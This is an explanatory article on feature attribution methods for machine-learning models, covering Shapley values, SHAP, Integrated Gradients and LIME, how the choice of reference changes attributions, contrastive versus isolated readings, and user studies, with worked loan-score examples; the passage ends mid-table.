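# Contrastive and isolated readings of feature attributions in machine-learning models

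## Feature attributions and two ways of reading them

A feature attribution divides a single output of a machine-learning model among the model's inputs, called features, by assigning each one a number. The features might be income and collateral in a model that scores loan applicants, and are usually words in a model that classifies text. If an applicant scores 30, an attribution might give 20 points to income and 10 to collateral. Developers compute attributions after training a model to trace errors, look for bias, or explain a decision to the person it affects.

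The common methods compute attributions, such as the 20 for income, by comparing model outputs, most often the output for the case at hand and the output for some other input. A different comparison can give different numbers, so how much a reader can learn from the 20 depends on knowing what was compared. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say that no attribution is free of assumptions, and they ask researchers to report the assumptions along with the numbers.

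### The Shapley value and its reference

The best-known way to compute an attribution comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a joint payout among players who contribute unequally. Each player receives the average amount they add when they join the group, taken over all possible orders of arrival. *Interpreting Machine Learning Models With SHAP* (Molnar, 2023) illustrates the rule with three friends who share a taxi for 51 dollars. Alice adds 15 dollars to the fare if the taxi is empty, 3 dollars if only Charlie is already in it, and nothing if Bob is. Of the six possible orders, two put Alice first, one puts her after Charlie alone, and three put her after Bob. Her share is (2 × 15 + 1 × 3 + 3 × 0) / 6 = 5.50 dollars. The same calculation gives Bob 15.50 dollars and Charlie 30, and the three shares add up to the fare.

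In 2010 Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko proposed using the rule to explain the predictions of machine-learning models. The features take the place of the players and the model's output takes the place of the payout. For a model with $n$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features, $S$ ranges over every subset that excludes $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The bracketed term is the marginal contribution of $i$, the change in output from adding $i$ to $S$. The fraction is the share of the $n!$ orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$.

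The difficulty sits in the word "present". Most models cannot take an input with a gap in it, so an analyst who wants a feature to be absent has to put some other value in its place. The input that supplies these values is the reference, also called the baseline. For an input $x$ and a single reference $x'$,

$$v(S)=f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})$$

which means that the features in $S$ keep their values from $x$ and all the others take theirs from $x'$. Often the reference is a whole set of inputs, the background data, and $v(S)$ is then the average output over that set.

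Other methods define absence differently. Shapley regression values, an older method, need no stand-in values because the analyst trains a new model for every subset of the features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines $v(S)$ as the expected output given the values of the features in $S$, so the absent features vary only in ways consistent with the present ones. Sarpong and Commey point out that this conditional version and the plain average over background data match only when the features are statistically independent.

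Whichever definition the analyst picks, Shapley values have a property called completeness: they add up to the output minus the reference output. For a single reference,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i=f(x)-f(x')$$

and for a set of references the average output replaces $f(x')$. Game theorists call the property efficiency, and Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy.

Completeness means that an attribution divides the difference between a prediction and a baseline, such as the average prediction. Molnar gives the example of an apartment that a model prices at €300,000, when the average prediction for all apartments is €310,000. A nearby park contributes €30,000, the floor area €10,000, the second-floor location nothing, and a ban on cats minus €50,000. These contributions sum to minus €10,000, the difference between this apartment's predicted price and the average. Someone who did not know the average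 would struggle to interpret them.

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies completeness and three other conditions. Two players who contribute equally to every group must receive equal shares (symmetry), a player who never changes the result must receive nothing (dummy), and a player's share in the sum of two games must equal the sum of its shares in each (additivity). The proof takes $v$ as given, so it does not determine which reference to use. Two analysts who accept all four conditions can still report different numbers for the same prediction if they use different references.

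### A loan score worked through

A model with two features is small enough to compute by hand. Suppose a lender scores applicants by

$$f(a,b)=10a+20ab$$

where $a$ is 1 if the applicant has a steady income and 0 if not, and $b$ is 1 if the applicant can offer collateral and 0 if not. Income is worth 10 points by itself. Collateral is worth nothing by itself, but together with a steady income it adds another 20.

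The input (1,1) is an applicant who has both features, and the reference (0,0) is an applicant who has neither. The formula uses four outputs: $f(0,0)=0$, $f(1,0)=10$, $f(0,1)=0$ and $f(1,1)=30$. The two features can be ordered in two ways.

| Order | Income adds | Collateral adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 10 − 0 = 10 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Collateral first | 30 − 0 = 30 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 20 | 10 |

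The Shapley value of income is 20 and that of collateral is 10. They sum to 30, which is $f(1,1)-f(0,0)$, as completeness requires. Income gets the 10 points it adds on its own, plus half of the 20 points that the two features add only together. Collateral gets the other half.

### SHAP, Integrated Gradients and LIME

SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, applies Shapley values to model predictions. The number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature, so SHAP software usually estimates the values from a sample of subsets or exploits the structure of a particular type of model.

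Integrated Gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, adds up the model's gradient along a straight line from the reference to the input. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes with each feature. The method suits neural networks because their gradients can be computed quickly.

LIME, published by Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin in 2016, changes the input in many small ways, records the outputs, and fits a linear model to them. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution.

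The three methods give similar results on the loan score. If the formula also holds for values between 0 and 1, the path of Integrated Gradients runs through the points $(\alpha,\alpha)$, where the gradient is $10+20\alpha$ for income and $20\alpha$ for collateral. The averages over the path are again 20 and 10. A linear model fitted to all four possible inputs with equal weight, a simplified version of LIME, also has the coefficients 20 and 10, but its constant term is −5, so it predicts 25 for the applicant, five points below the true score.

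Sources disagree about whether LIME guarantees completeness. Molnar lists LIME among the methods that have completeness in a 2023 book, but says in the online chapter *Shapley Values* that LIME does not guarantee it. Lundberg and Lee agree that it does not, and the arithmetic supports this. They also show that one particular weighting of the altered inputs fixes the problem by making the linear fit reproduce the Shapley values exactly.

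### The isolated and the contrastive reading

A reader can interpret "income 20, collateral 10" in two ways. An isolated reading treats each value as the importance of a feature, without mentioning a comparison, as in "income matters a lot to this score" or "income is twice as important as collateral." A contrastive reading ties each value to a named comparison, as in "income accounts for 20 of the 30 points that separate this applicant from one with neither income nor collateral."

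Both readings use the same numbers. The isolated reading leaves out the reference, even though the analyst had to choose one to calculate the numbers. This may do little harm in simple settings. If everyone in a bank's credit department always compares with the same reference, nobody needs to repeat it. But a reader who assumes a different reference, or none, can misinterpret the attributions.

### Fact and foil

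In a 1990 essay on contrastive explanation, the philosopher Peter Lipton argued that many why-questions have the form "why P rather than Q?". P is what happened, which he called the fact, and Q is the alternative that did not happen, which he called the foil. A good answer cites something in the causal history of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. It leaves out causes that would have been present either way, however important they were.

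Tim Miller brought this work to computer scientists in a 2019 review of what philosophy, psychology and cognitive science have found about explanation. One of his main conclusions was that people ask for contrastive explanations even when they don't state the foil. In his example, a program identifies arthropods in pictures. If a user asks why it labelled a picture a spider rather than a beetle, the program should cite the eight legs, since beetles have six. It might need to cite a different feature if the user asked about another foil.

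Miller also describes a distinction, drawn by the philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, that matters for attributions. One can ask why an object has one property rather than another, such as why a picture has the label "spider" rather than "beetle". One can also ask why an object has a property that a second object lacks, such as why one applicant scores 30 when another scores 0.

This helps resolve an apparent conflict over whether Shapley values are contrastive. In *Shapley Values*, Molnar lists contrast among their strengths, because an analyst can compare a prediction with a subset of the data or even with a single data point. *RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024), a paper on explaining ranked lists such as search results, cites Miller for nearly the opposite complaint, that SHAP values do not necessarily have the contrastive form people expect. *Problems with Shapley-value-based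 explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2020) likewise argues that Shapley values are not a natural answer to what people want from an explanation. Molnar is describing contrast with other inputs, whereas a person who asks "why P rather than Q?" often has a second outcome in mind, and a standard SHAP value for P does not involve Q.

### The warning about values "in isolation"

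Heuss and colleagues also state the case against the isolated reading most clearly. They write that "attribution values can be hard to interpret in isolation" and recommend comparing them with the values for other decisions of the same model. They write this after describing an experiment with an invented model that ranks job candidates, in which they compared how much each feature counted across searches.

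They attribute the idea to Molnar's 2023 book, without giving a chapter or page. Molnar makes a narrower point in *Shapley Values*, that the interpretation of a Shapley value always refers to the dataset that supplied the replacement values. His example is a male penguin to which a model gives a 21% probability of being female. When the penguin is compared with penguins of every species, most of its features lower that probability. When it is compared only with penguins of its own species, body weight accounts for the low probability. In April 2025, Molnar published a post in his newsletter, *Mindful Modeler*, titled "SHAP Interpretations Depend on Background Data".

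Molnar's claim is about the reference. Heuss and colleagues go further and hold that a value is easier to understand next to other attributions even when the reference stays the same. It seems fairest to credit Molnar with the dependence on background data and Heuss and colleagues with the general advice to compare. They also present it as advice, and they consider the most important next step to be finding out whether contrastive use makes attributions more useful in practice.

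### Four things to compare with

An analyst can interpret an attribution relative to a reference, a foil, an explanation objective or another query. A reference is the other input, or set of inputs, used in the calculation. For example, an analyst might ask why one applicant scores 30 when another with neither income nor collateral scores 0. A foil is a different outcome for the same input, as in "why a spider rather than a beetle?"

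The explanation objective is the single number, computed from the model's output, that the attribution divides among the features. When the output is not a single number, such as a ranked list, the objective needs to be chosen with care. For example, the question might be which features put these ten documents at the top, rather than which features determined the order of the whole list. A query is one request to the model, which in a ranking system is one search with its own candidates. Comparing queries leads to questions like "why does the candidate's university count for more in this search than in that one?"

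The analyst has to choose the reference, the objective and any foil before computing an attribution, because they are inputs to the formula. Comparing two queries or two objectives requires a finished attribution for each.

### Attributions and counterfactual explanations

Contrastive attributions are easy to confuse with counterfactual explanations because both involve an alternative outcome. A counterfactual explanation lists changes to the input that would alter the output. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) and Molnar's chapter *Local Model-Agnostic Methods* both treat it as a separate form of explanation. An attribution divides up a difference in output between cases the analyst has already chosen, whereas a counterfactual method searches for a case with the desired output.

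Molnar warns in particular against reading a Shapley value as a forecast. It does not justify a statement such as "if I earned €300 more a year, my credit score would rise by 5 points", and a positive value does not mean that raising the feature would raise the prediction. A Shapley value also does not measure how the prediction would change if the model were trained without the feature.

The loan score shows that Shapley values and counterfactual explanations can highlight entirely different features. Suppose the lender approves every applicant with at least 25 points, and a person with a steady income but no collateral applies. The score is $f(1,0)=10$, so the lender refuses. Against the reference (0,0), the Shapley value of income is 10 and that of collateral is 0, because neither this applicant nor the reference has any collateral. But the counterfactual explanation consists of collateral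 alone, because with collateral the applicant would score 30 and the lender would approve the loan.

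## Why a single attribution value is hard to interpret

Suppose the applicant who scored 30 in the loan example receives a letter showing one line of the attribution, "steady income: +20". The applicant might conclude that losing the income would lower the score by 20 points, that a higher value would raise the score further, or just that the lender's model uses income. All three readings are natural, but each is wrong for some very simple models.

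### Removing a feature

The first reading fails in the loan model. Without a steady income, the applicant would score $f(0,1)=0$, a drop of 30 points, not 20. Without collateral, the score would be $f(1,0)=10$, a drop of 20 points, not 10. The two drops add up to 50, more than the applicant's total score of 30, because each includes the 20 points that income and collateral add only when both are present. Attribution values that must sum to 30 therefore cannot equal these drops.

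The effect of removing a feature is its marginal contribution when it is added last. The Shapley value averages this with the feature's contributions in all the other orders. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, by Kumar and colleagues, includes a model in which this averaging removes every difference between the features. The model multiplies its inputs, which vary independently around an average of zero. The expected product is zero while any input is absent, so the last input added contributes the whole output, whichever input it is. All features therefore receive equal shares, so if the inputs are 1 and 10, the output is 10 and each feature receives 5.

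### Raising a feature

A feature can have a positive attribution even when increasing it would lower the output. Kumar and colleagues give an example with a single feature, $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0. At $x=1$ the output is 2, so the Shapley value of the feature is also 2. This is the model's maximum output, so any change to $x$ would lower the output.

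Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such cases are unavoidable for a large group of methods. They imagine a user who sees only the attribution and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour in some interval around the input, for example that the output rises with feature $j$ or that it falls. Any rule for deciding has a specificity, the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and a sensitivity, the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. The theorem states that

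$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

when both are measured on the models for which the rule does worst. A coin toss, which ignores the attribution altogether, already achieves 0.5 for each. So no rule comes with a guarantee of beating a guess.

The theorem requires the attribution method to be complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's value depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both requirements. The reference, or some of the background data, must also lie outside the interval that interests the user. Finally, the class of possible models must include models that behave in either of the two ways inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

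One feature and one reference are enough to see why the theorem holds. Completeness then fixes the attribution at $f(x)-f(x')$. Let the input be 1 and the reference 0, and compare three models:

- $f_A(t)=2t$.
- $f_B(t)=6t$ up to $t=0.5$, and $4-2t$ from there on.
- $f_C(t)=|2t-1|$.

The outputs of models A and B both go from 0 at the reference to 2 at the input, so the feature's attribution is 2 in each, even though A's output is rising at the input and B's is falling. Model C outputs 1 at both points, so the feature's attribution is 0, yet near the input the model's output changes by two units for every unit of the feature. Because a model's output can vary freely between the reference and the neighbourhood of the input, any local behaviour can occur with any attribution. The argument extends by linearity to models with many features, because in a model that ignores all but one feature,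 that feature has the same attribution as in the one-feature case.

Bilodeau and colleagues quote a cancer-trial study in which researchers treated Shapley values close to zero as evidence that an eligibility criterion had no effect on a trial's survival results. The theorem implies that the values alone do not support this inference.

The theorem describes the worst case, and a model trained on real data may behave better, so the paper also examines other cases. For the simple family $f(x)=ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, it shows that for an input of 1 and certain backgrounds the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope of the model at least a quarter of the time. It also reports experiments with neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets, which tested whether attributions could predict the direction in which the output would move, or whether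 it would move much at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the tabular tasks. On images, all the methods were near chance.

The result does not apply to linear models, and the gradient reliably detects whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change. A user can also skip attribution and run the model on many altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten features and a model whose output cannot change faster than its input, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the models whose output shifts by more than 1% when the features shift by 5%, with no false alarms. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable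 requirements at once, but this is a different claim. The value of 2 for models A and B correctly divides the difference between input and reference but contains no information about the slope.

### Whether the model uses the feature

The weakest reading of "steady income: +20" is that the model uses income. Whether even this is justified depends on how the method fills in absent features. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) describes a moving company that scores job applicants on whether they are male and whether they lift well. Half the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are women who do not. None of the women lift well. One model scores every man 1 and every woman 0, and does not use lifting ability.

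Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP using the conditional version of $v(S)$, the expected output given the features in $S$. For a man who lifts well, the expected score is 0.9 when no features are known, because 90% of applicants are men. It rises to 1 once the applicant is known to be male. It also rises to 1 if the only known fact is that the applicant lifts well, because every good lifter in the data is a man.

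| Order | Male adds | Lifting adds |
|---|---|---|
| Male first | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Lifting first | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Someone auditing the company for sex discrimination would think the model gives sex and lifting equal weight, when it actually uses only sex.

Merrick and Taly computed three other versions of the Shapley value for the same applicant. KernelSHAP, the estimation procedure that Lundberg and Lee published with their definition, draws absent features from the background data without regard to the present features. Quantitative Input Influence (QII) draws each absent feature separately. IME, the method of Štrumbelj and Kononenko, draws from all possible values with equal probability. Merrick and Taly also added a second model, which hires only men who lift well and so treats the two features identically.

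| Model and feature | SHAP (conditional) | KernelSHAP | QII | IME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hires all men: male | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Hires all men: lifting | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hires men who lift: male | 0.028 | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.375 |
| Hires men who lift: lifting | 0.472 | 0.450 | 0.475 | 0.375 |

The last three methods assign zero to the irrelevant feature. For the second model, though, only IME assigns equal values to the two features. The other methods assign "male" a small share because most applicants are male, so being male hardly distinguishes this applicant from the background.

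Kumar and colleagues report an argument for the conditional version, which is that a feature matters if it carries information about another feature the model uses. This can help expose a proxy, such as a neighbourhood that stands in for race. But they also show that the conditional values depend on which columns the analyst counts as features. If the moving company's data contained the lifting result twice, under two names, sex and the two lifting columns would get 0.033 each. Lifting's combined share would then be twice that of sex, even though the model ignores lifting.

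Ignoring the links between features also causes problems, because it creates inputs that could not exist. Suppose a model has a third feature that is always the product of the first two. Drawing the third at random while holding the others fixed produces combinations that never appeared in training, and the attribution still uses the model's outputs for them. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and others, who exploited this to build models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the artificial ones, so that KernelSHAP makes them look fair.

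### The average prediction as the foil

Kumar and colleagues conclude from completeness that Shapley values with background data explain why the model predicted $f(x)$ rather than the average prediction, $E(f(x))$, whether or not anyone asked for that comparison. They add that the data may contain no case with the average output, so nobody who understands the situation would expect that output.

The moving company example shows how odd the question behind an attribution can be. The first model's average score is 0.9, but every applicant scores either 0 or 1. A woman whom the model rejects presumably wants to know why she scored 0 rather than 1, but her attribution explains why she scored 0 rather than 0.9. Merrick and Taly propose choosing reference cases that fit the question being asked.

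A second objection is to averaging over orders. Each marginal contribution contrasts a group of features with the same group plus one more, and Kumar and colleagues doubt that an average of all these contrasts is a sensible summary, because people explain things selectively. Kumar and colleagues borrow Lipton's example of a beetle that grows long wings only at certain temperatures, and only if it has at least one of two mutations. When asked why a beetle with both mutations has long wings and another beetle does not, people prefer to cite the temperature, because neither mutation was necessary. If the reference is a beetle without the mutations or the required temperature, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, even though removing either mutation alone would change nothing.

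### Probability or log-odds

Attribution values for the same prediction also depend on the units of the output. Many classifiers compute a raw score, the logit, and then convert it to a probability $p$. With two classes, the logit is usually the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Sarpong and Commey define attributions on the raw score for models with several classes, while data scientists in one interview study described SHAP values as adding up to a probability. A chart that doesn't label its units could show contributions to either the raw score or the probability.

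In a model whose log-odds are $-1+2a+4b$, where $a$ and $b$ are 0 or 1, the input (1,1) has Shapley values of 2 and 4 on the log-odds scale against the reference (0,0). Removing either feature lowers the log-odds by exactly its Shapley value. The probabilities for neither feature, $a$ alone, $b$ alone and both are 0.27, 0.73, 0.95 and 0.99. Adding $a$ raises the probability by 0.46 if it comes before $b$ but only 0.04 if it comes after, so its Shapley value on the probability scale is the average, 0.25. Yet removing $a$ from the input (1,1) would lower the probability by four percentage points, not 25. The two differ because converting log-odds to probabilities creates an interaction between the features.

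Even the sign of an attribution can depend on whether the model's output is expressed in log-odds or probability. Suppose a model has one feature and the background data consist of two people with log-odds of −6 and 2, or probabilities of 0.002 and 0.881. Their averages are −2 and 0.44. A third person has log-odds of −1, or a probability of 0.27. Relative to the averages, the feature's attribution for this person is +1 in log-odds and −0.17 in probability. Both values are correct, so whether the feature appears to raise or lower the prediction depends on which one a reader sees.

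### Disagreement between methods

Analysts who distrust a single number often compute a second one with another method. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use attributions in their work. Twenty-two said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another. Twenty-four of the 25 thought the sizes of the values were not directly comparable across methods, and instead looked at which features ranked highest, in what order, and with what sign.

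Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures and applied them to six methods on four datasets. Agreement between methods varied widely with the type of data. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. For images divided into patches, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked the patches very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. For single pixels, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. In a follow-up survey, 86% of the responses about how to resolve a disagreement were either arbitrary rules, such as relying on a favourite method, or admissions of not knowing.

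Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, so their values don't contradict each other. In the one-feature model $2-(x-1)^2$, a person with $x=2$ has an output of 1, which is one above the average, so the Shapley value is +1. The gradient at that point is −2. The Shapley value compares the person's output with the average, while the gradient describes the effect of a small change in $x$ from 2. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) likewise attributes most of the disagreement to differences in how the methods measure effects, rather than to some explanations being better than others. Sarpong and Commey call the question of which method is correct "usually ill-posed".

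*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) fits this account but does not settle it. The paper compares SHAP and LIME when the analyst sorts a numerical feature such as age into bins. Changes in the SHAP value of age correlated with changes in the predicted probability at between 0.42 and 0.76, compared with about 0.10 for LIME. One would expect this if LIME's coefficient measures a local slope and leaves any shift in the overall level to the constant term. But LIME's results also vary more from run to run, and the experiment could not rule out that this noise hid a real effect.

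*XALIGN* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing explanations visually, treats agreement between methods as evidence that a pattern is not an artefact of one technique, though not as proof that the pattern is correct or causal. Such agreement is also evidence about one model only. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) uses the same method on models of different types that make the same predictions, and finds that their SHAP values can still differ.

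### How people read attribution values

The failures described so far are logical. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) used a placebo to test whether such failures mislead people in practice. They recruited 796 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked each person ten times which of two models would predict Airbnb prices more accurately. Each trial showed both models' predictions and errors for one listing, along with bar charts of the most important features. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The test listings were all from New York, so the New York model was the right choice.

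Each participant saw only one kind of chart, which showed SHAP values, linear regression coefficients (ridge or lasso), or random numbers. Half the design used 19 numerical features (dense data), and the other half added eight more, most of them categorical (sparse data). The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Data | Random (placebo) | Ridge | Lasso | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 49.5 | 55.1 | 54.1 | 52.6 |
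| Sparse | 60.2 | 46.7 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Both | 54.8 | 50.9 | 54.2 | 61.6 |

The placebo did surprisingly well on the sparse data. Dinu and colleagues suspect that participants chose the model with the smaller error on the listing in front of them, which would have been right in six of the ten sparse trials. Compared with the placebo, SHAP raised the share of correct choices by 9 percentage points on the sparse data and 3 on the dense data, while the ridge coefficients lowered it by 13 points on the sparse data. The 9-point gain may overstate SHAP's benefit, because the better model may have been easier to spot. The two SHAP models had test accuracies of 0.65 and 0.29 on the sparse data, compared with 0.61 and 0.46 for the ridge models. The study also asked novices to choose between models, not to interpret a particular value, so it provides only indirect evidence about the isolated reading.

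In a more direct test, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (*Explanation Navigator*, September 2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored requests for a higher credit card limit. All nine could read from a SHAP chart which features had counted most and whether each had raised or lowered the score. Four also took the sign and size of a SHAP value to show what would happen if the feature changed. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so "their values were low and we need to increase them".

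The researchers then ran an online study with 316 participants, who could answer any question with "cannot tell from this explanation". Among those who saw a SHAP chart with only a brief note explaining it, 67.6% of answers were correct when the chart contained the answer. When it did not, participants recognised this only 28.7% of the time. That rate rose to 49.7% with a chatbot that explained the chart's limits during a practice phase, and to 65.7% with one that also supplied a more suitable explanation. Xuan and colleagues counted "which two factors had the biggest impact?" as a question the chart could answer, with no mention of a reference, so their figures measure mistakes about the effects of changing a feature but not mistakes about what the score is compared with.

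Experience does not seem to remove the problem. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. For each review, participants saw either no explanation or one of eight versions of the Shapley value, which differed in how they defined an absent feature. None of the versions reliably improved the accuracy of decisions, but several made reviewers more confident. With the conditional version, the odds of a higher confidence rating were 1.58 times those without an explanation. However, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed and cites studies in which explanations made people less likely to rely on a model when they should not.

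### When an isolated reading is safe

Defenders of attributions can point to settings where a value means roughly what it seems to mean. The clearest is an additive model, in which each feature contributes separately. For a linear model $f(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_nx_n$ with independent features, Kumar and colleagues derive

$$\phi_i=\beta_i\,(x_i-E[X_i])$$

where $E[X_i]$ is the feature's average in the background data. The feature adds the same amount in every order, so the averaging changes nothing. Replacing the feature by its average costs exactly $\phi_i$, and the values of different features can be compared and added. Once the reader knows the reference, there is little left to misunderstand about removal.

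The other two readings need care even here. Suppose a credit score falls by 2 points for each missed payment, and an applicant has missed one payment when the average is three. The value is $-2\times(1-3)=+4$, but missing more payments would not raise the score. An applicant with exactly three missed payments would get a value of zero, even though each one lowers the score. To find the direction of the effect, the reader has to divide the value by the feature's distance from the average, which recovers the coefficient $-2$. This works because the model is linear. It fails in the curved model $2-(x-1)^2$, where the division gives 2 for the person with $x=1$, although the model is flat at that point.

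Even when a model is not additive, a non-zero attribution can show that its output depends on a feature, provided the method draws absent features without regard to the present ones, as KernelSHAP does. Kumar and colleagues call this interventional sampling, and they and Merrick and Taly agree that it never gives credit to an irrelevant feature. If changing a feature never alters the output, all its marginal contributions under this sampling are zero. A non-zero value for sex, if computed exactly in this way, therefore proves that the model's output depends on sex for at least some inputs, though perhaps only for combinations of features that no real applicant has. A value of zero does not prove that the output is independent of sex, because positive and negative contributions can cancel.

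## Choosing the inputs to compare with

In the loan example, income received 20 points and collateral 10 because the reference was a person with neither. A lender could also compare the applicant with someone who has a steady income but no collateral, or collateral but no income. Each comparison gives a different attribution for the same score of 30, and all are correct.

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, derived a short formula for the Shapley values of a model with two features and an interaction. For the loan score $f(a,b)=10a+20ab$, with input $(a,b)$ and reference $(a',b')$, it becomes

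$$\phi_{\text{income}}=(a-a')\,[10+10(b+b')],\qquad \phi_{\text{collateral}}=10\,(b-b')(a+a')$$

For the applicant (1,1), the three possible comparisons come out as follows.

| Reference | Reference's score | Points to divide | Income | Collateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), neither | 0 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| (1,0), income only | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| (0,1), collateral only | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

A feature gets an attribution of zero whenever the input and the reference share its value, because replacing that value with the reference's changes nothing. Income therefore gets zero against (1,0), although the applicant would score 0 without it. The references (0,0) and (0,1) both score 0, so the attributions total 30 points against either one, but they are divided differently between the features. To interpret the attributions, a reader needs to know the reference's features as well as its score.

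### Averaging over a set of references

Most software compares the input with a whole set of background data. Merrick and Taly proved that the resulting attribution is simply the average of the attributions against each member of the set. If $\phi_i(x,r)$ is the Shapley value of feature $i$ for input $x$ against the single reference $r$, and $D$ is the distribution that supplies the references, then

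$$\phi_i(x,D)=\mathbb{E}_{r\sim D}\,[\phi_i(x,r)]$$

With background data, $v(S)$ is an average of its single-reference versions. The Shapley formula is linear in $v$, because it only subtracts values of $v$ from each other, multiplies the differences by fixed weights and adds them up. Averaging $v$ over the references and then applying the formula therefore gives the same attributions as applying the formula for each reference and averaging the results.

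Suppose that half of a lender's past applicants had neither income nor collateral, 30% had only income and 20% had only collateral. Averaged over this group, income gets 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 30 = 16 points and collateral gets 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 0 = 11. They sum to 27, the applicant's 30 points minus the group's average score of 3. Comparing with a single "average applicant" gives different results. This imaginary person has 0.3 of an income and 0.2 of a collateral and scores 4.2, so the formula gives 15.4 points for income and 10.4 for collateral.

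The result covers every method that draws values for absent features without regard to the present ones, including KernelSHAP, QII and IME. Their attributions differ only because they weight the possible references differently. The result doesn't cover the conditional version, because its set of references changes with $S$.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) distinguishes two methods that analysts often use to shrink a large background set: taking a random sample and replacing the set with a few cluster centres. A random sample gives an estimate of the Shapley values for the full set, but cluster centres form a new background with its own Shapley values, so extra computing time will not make those values match the full set's.

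Changing the background can also reverse the sign of an attribution. In *Do Not Explain Without Context*, Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict footballers' market value and applied it to a goalkeeper with a rating of 82 for reflexes. Compared with all players, his reflexes added more to his predicted value than any other feature. Compared with other goalkeepers, they added less, and compared with the most valuable goalkeepers, they lowered it, because those players have even better reflexes. Someone advising him on what to practise would need the comparison with the most valuable goalkeepers.

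### Formulate, approximate, explain

Merrick and Taly turn the averaging result into a three-step procedure. The analyst first *formulates* a contrastive question that determines the references. If grading software gives an essay a B+, for example, Merrick and Taly suggest comparing it with the essays that received an A−, the next grade up, rather than with every essay submitted.

The analyst then *approximates* the answer by drawing $N$ references from the chosen group and computing an attribution against each one. In the last step, to *explain*, the analyst summarises the $N$ attributions. The usual summary is the mean, which has a 95% confidence interval of

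$$\bar\phi_i\pm\frac{1.96\,s_i}{\sqrt N}$$

where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of feature $i$'s values across the sample. If 100 references happened to match the lender's proportions exactly, income would have a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of about 11.2, so the interval would be 16 ± 2.2.

When a model has many features, the analyst also has to estimate the single-reference values, usually from random orderings of the features. The same formula then covers both sources of error, as long as each estimate is unbiased and the orderings do not depend on the references. Merrick and Taly know of no proof that KernelSHAP's estimates are unbiased, though they saw no sign of bias in their experiments.

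A narrow interval means only that the sample represents the chosen group well. With a million references, the interval for income would shrink almost to nothing around 16, even though the individual comparisons give only 0, 20 or 30. Merrick and Taly therefore advise analysts to check the spread before relying on a mean. When the spread is wide, they use k-means clustering to group references with similar attributions and report a mean for each cluster.

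### What the mean can hide

Merrick and Taly tried the procedure on three models with five features each. One predicts how many bicycles people will rent in a given hour. For 9 p.m. on a day in May 2012, it predicted 210 rentals, against an average prediction of 151. In the mean attribution, temperature accounts for 47 of the extra rentals and the hour of day for only 3. But in over 60% of the single comparisons, the hour has the largest attribution in absolute value.

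| Share of references | Average prediction | Hour | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27.6% | 28 | +140 | +32 |
| 32.5% | 131 | +31 | +38 |
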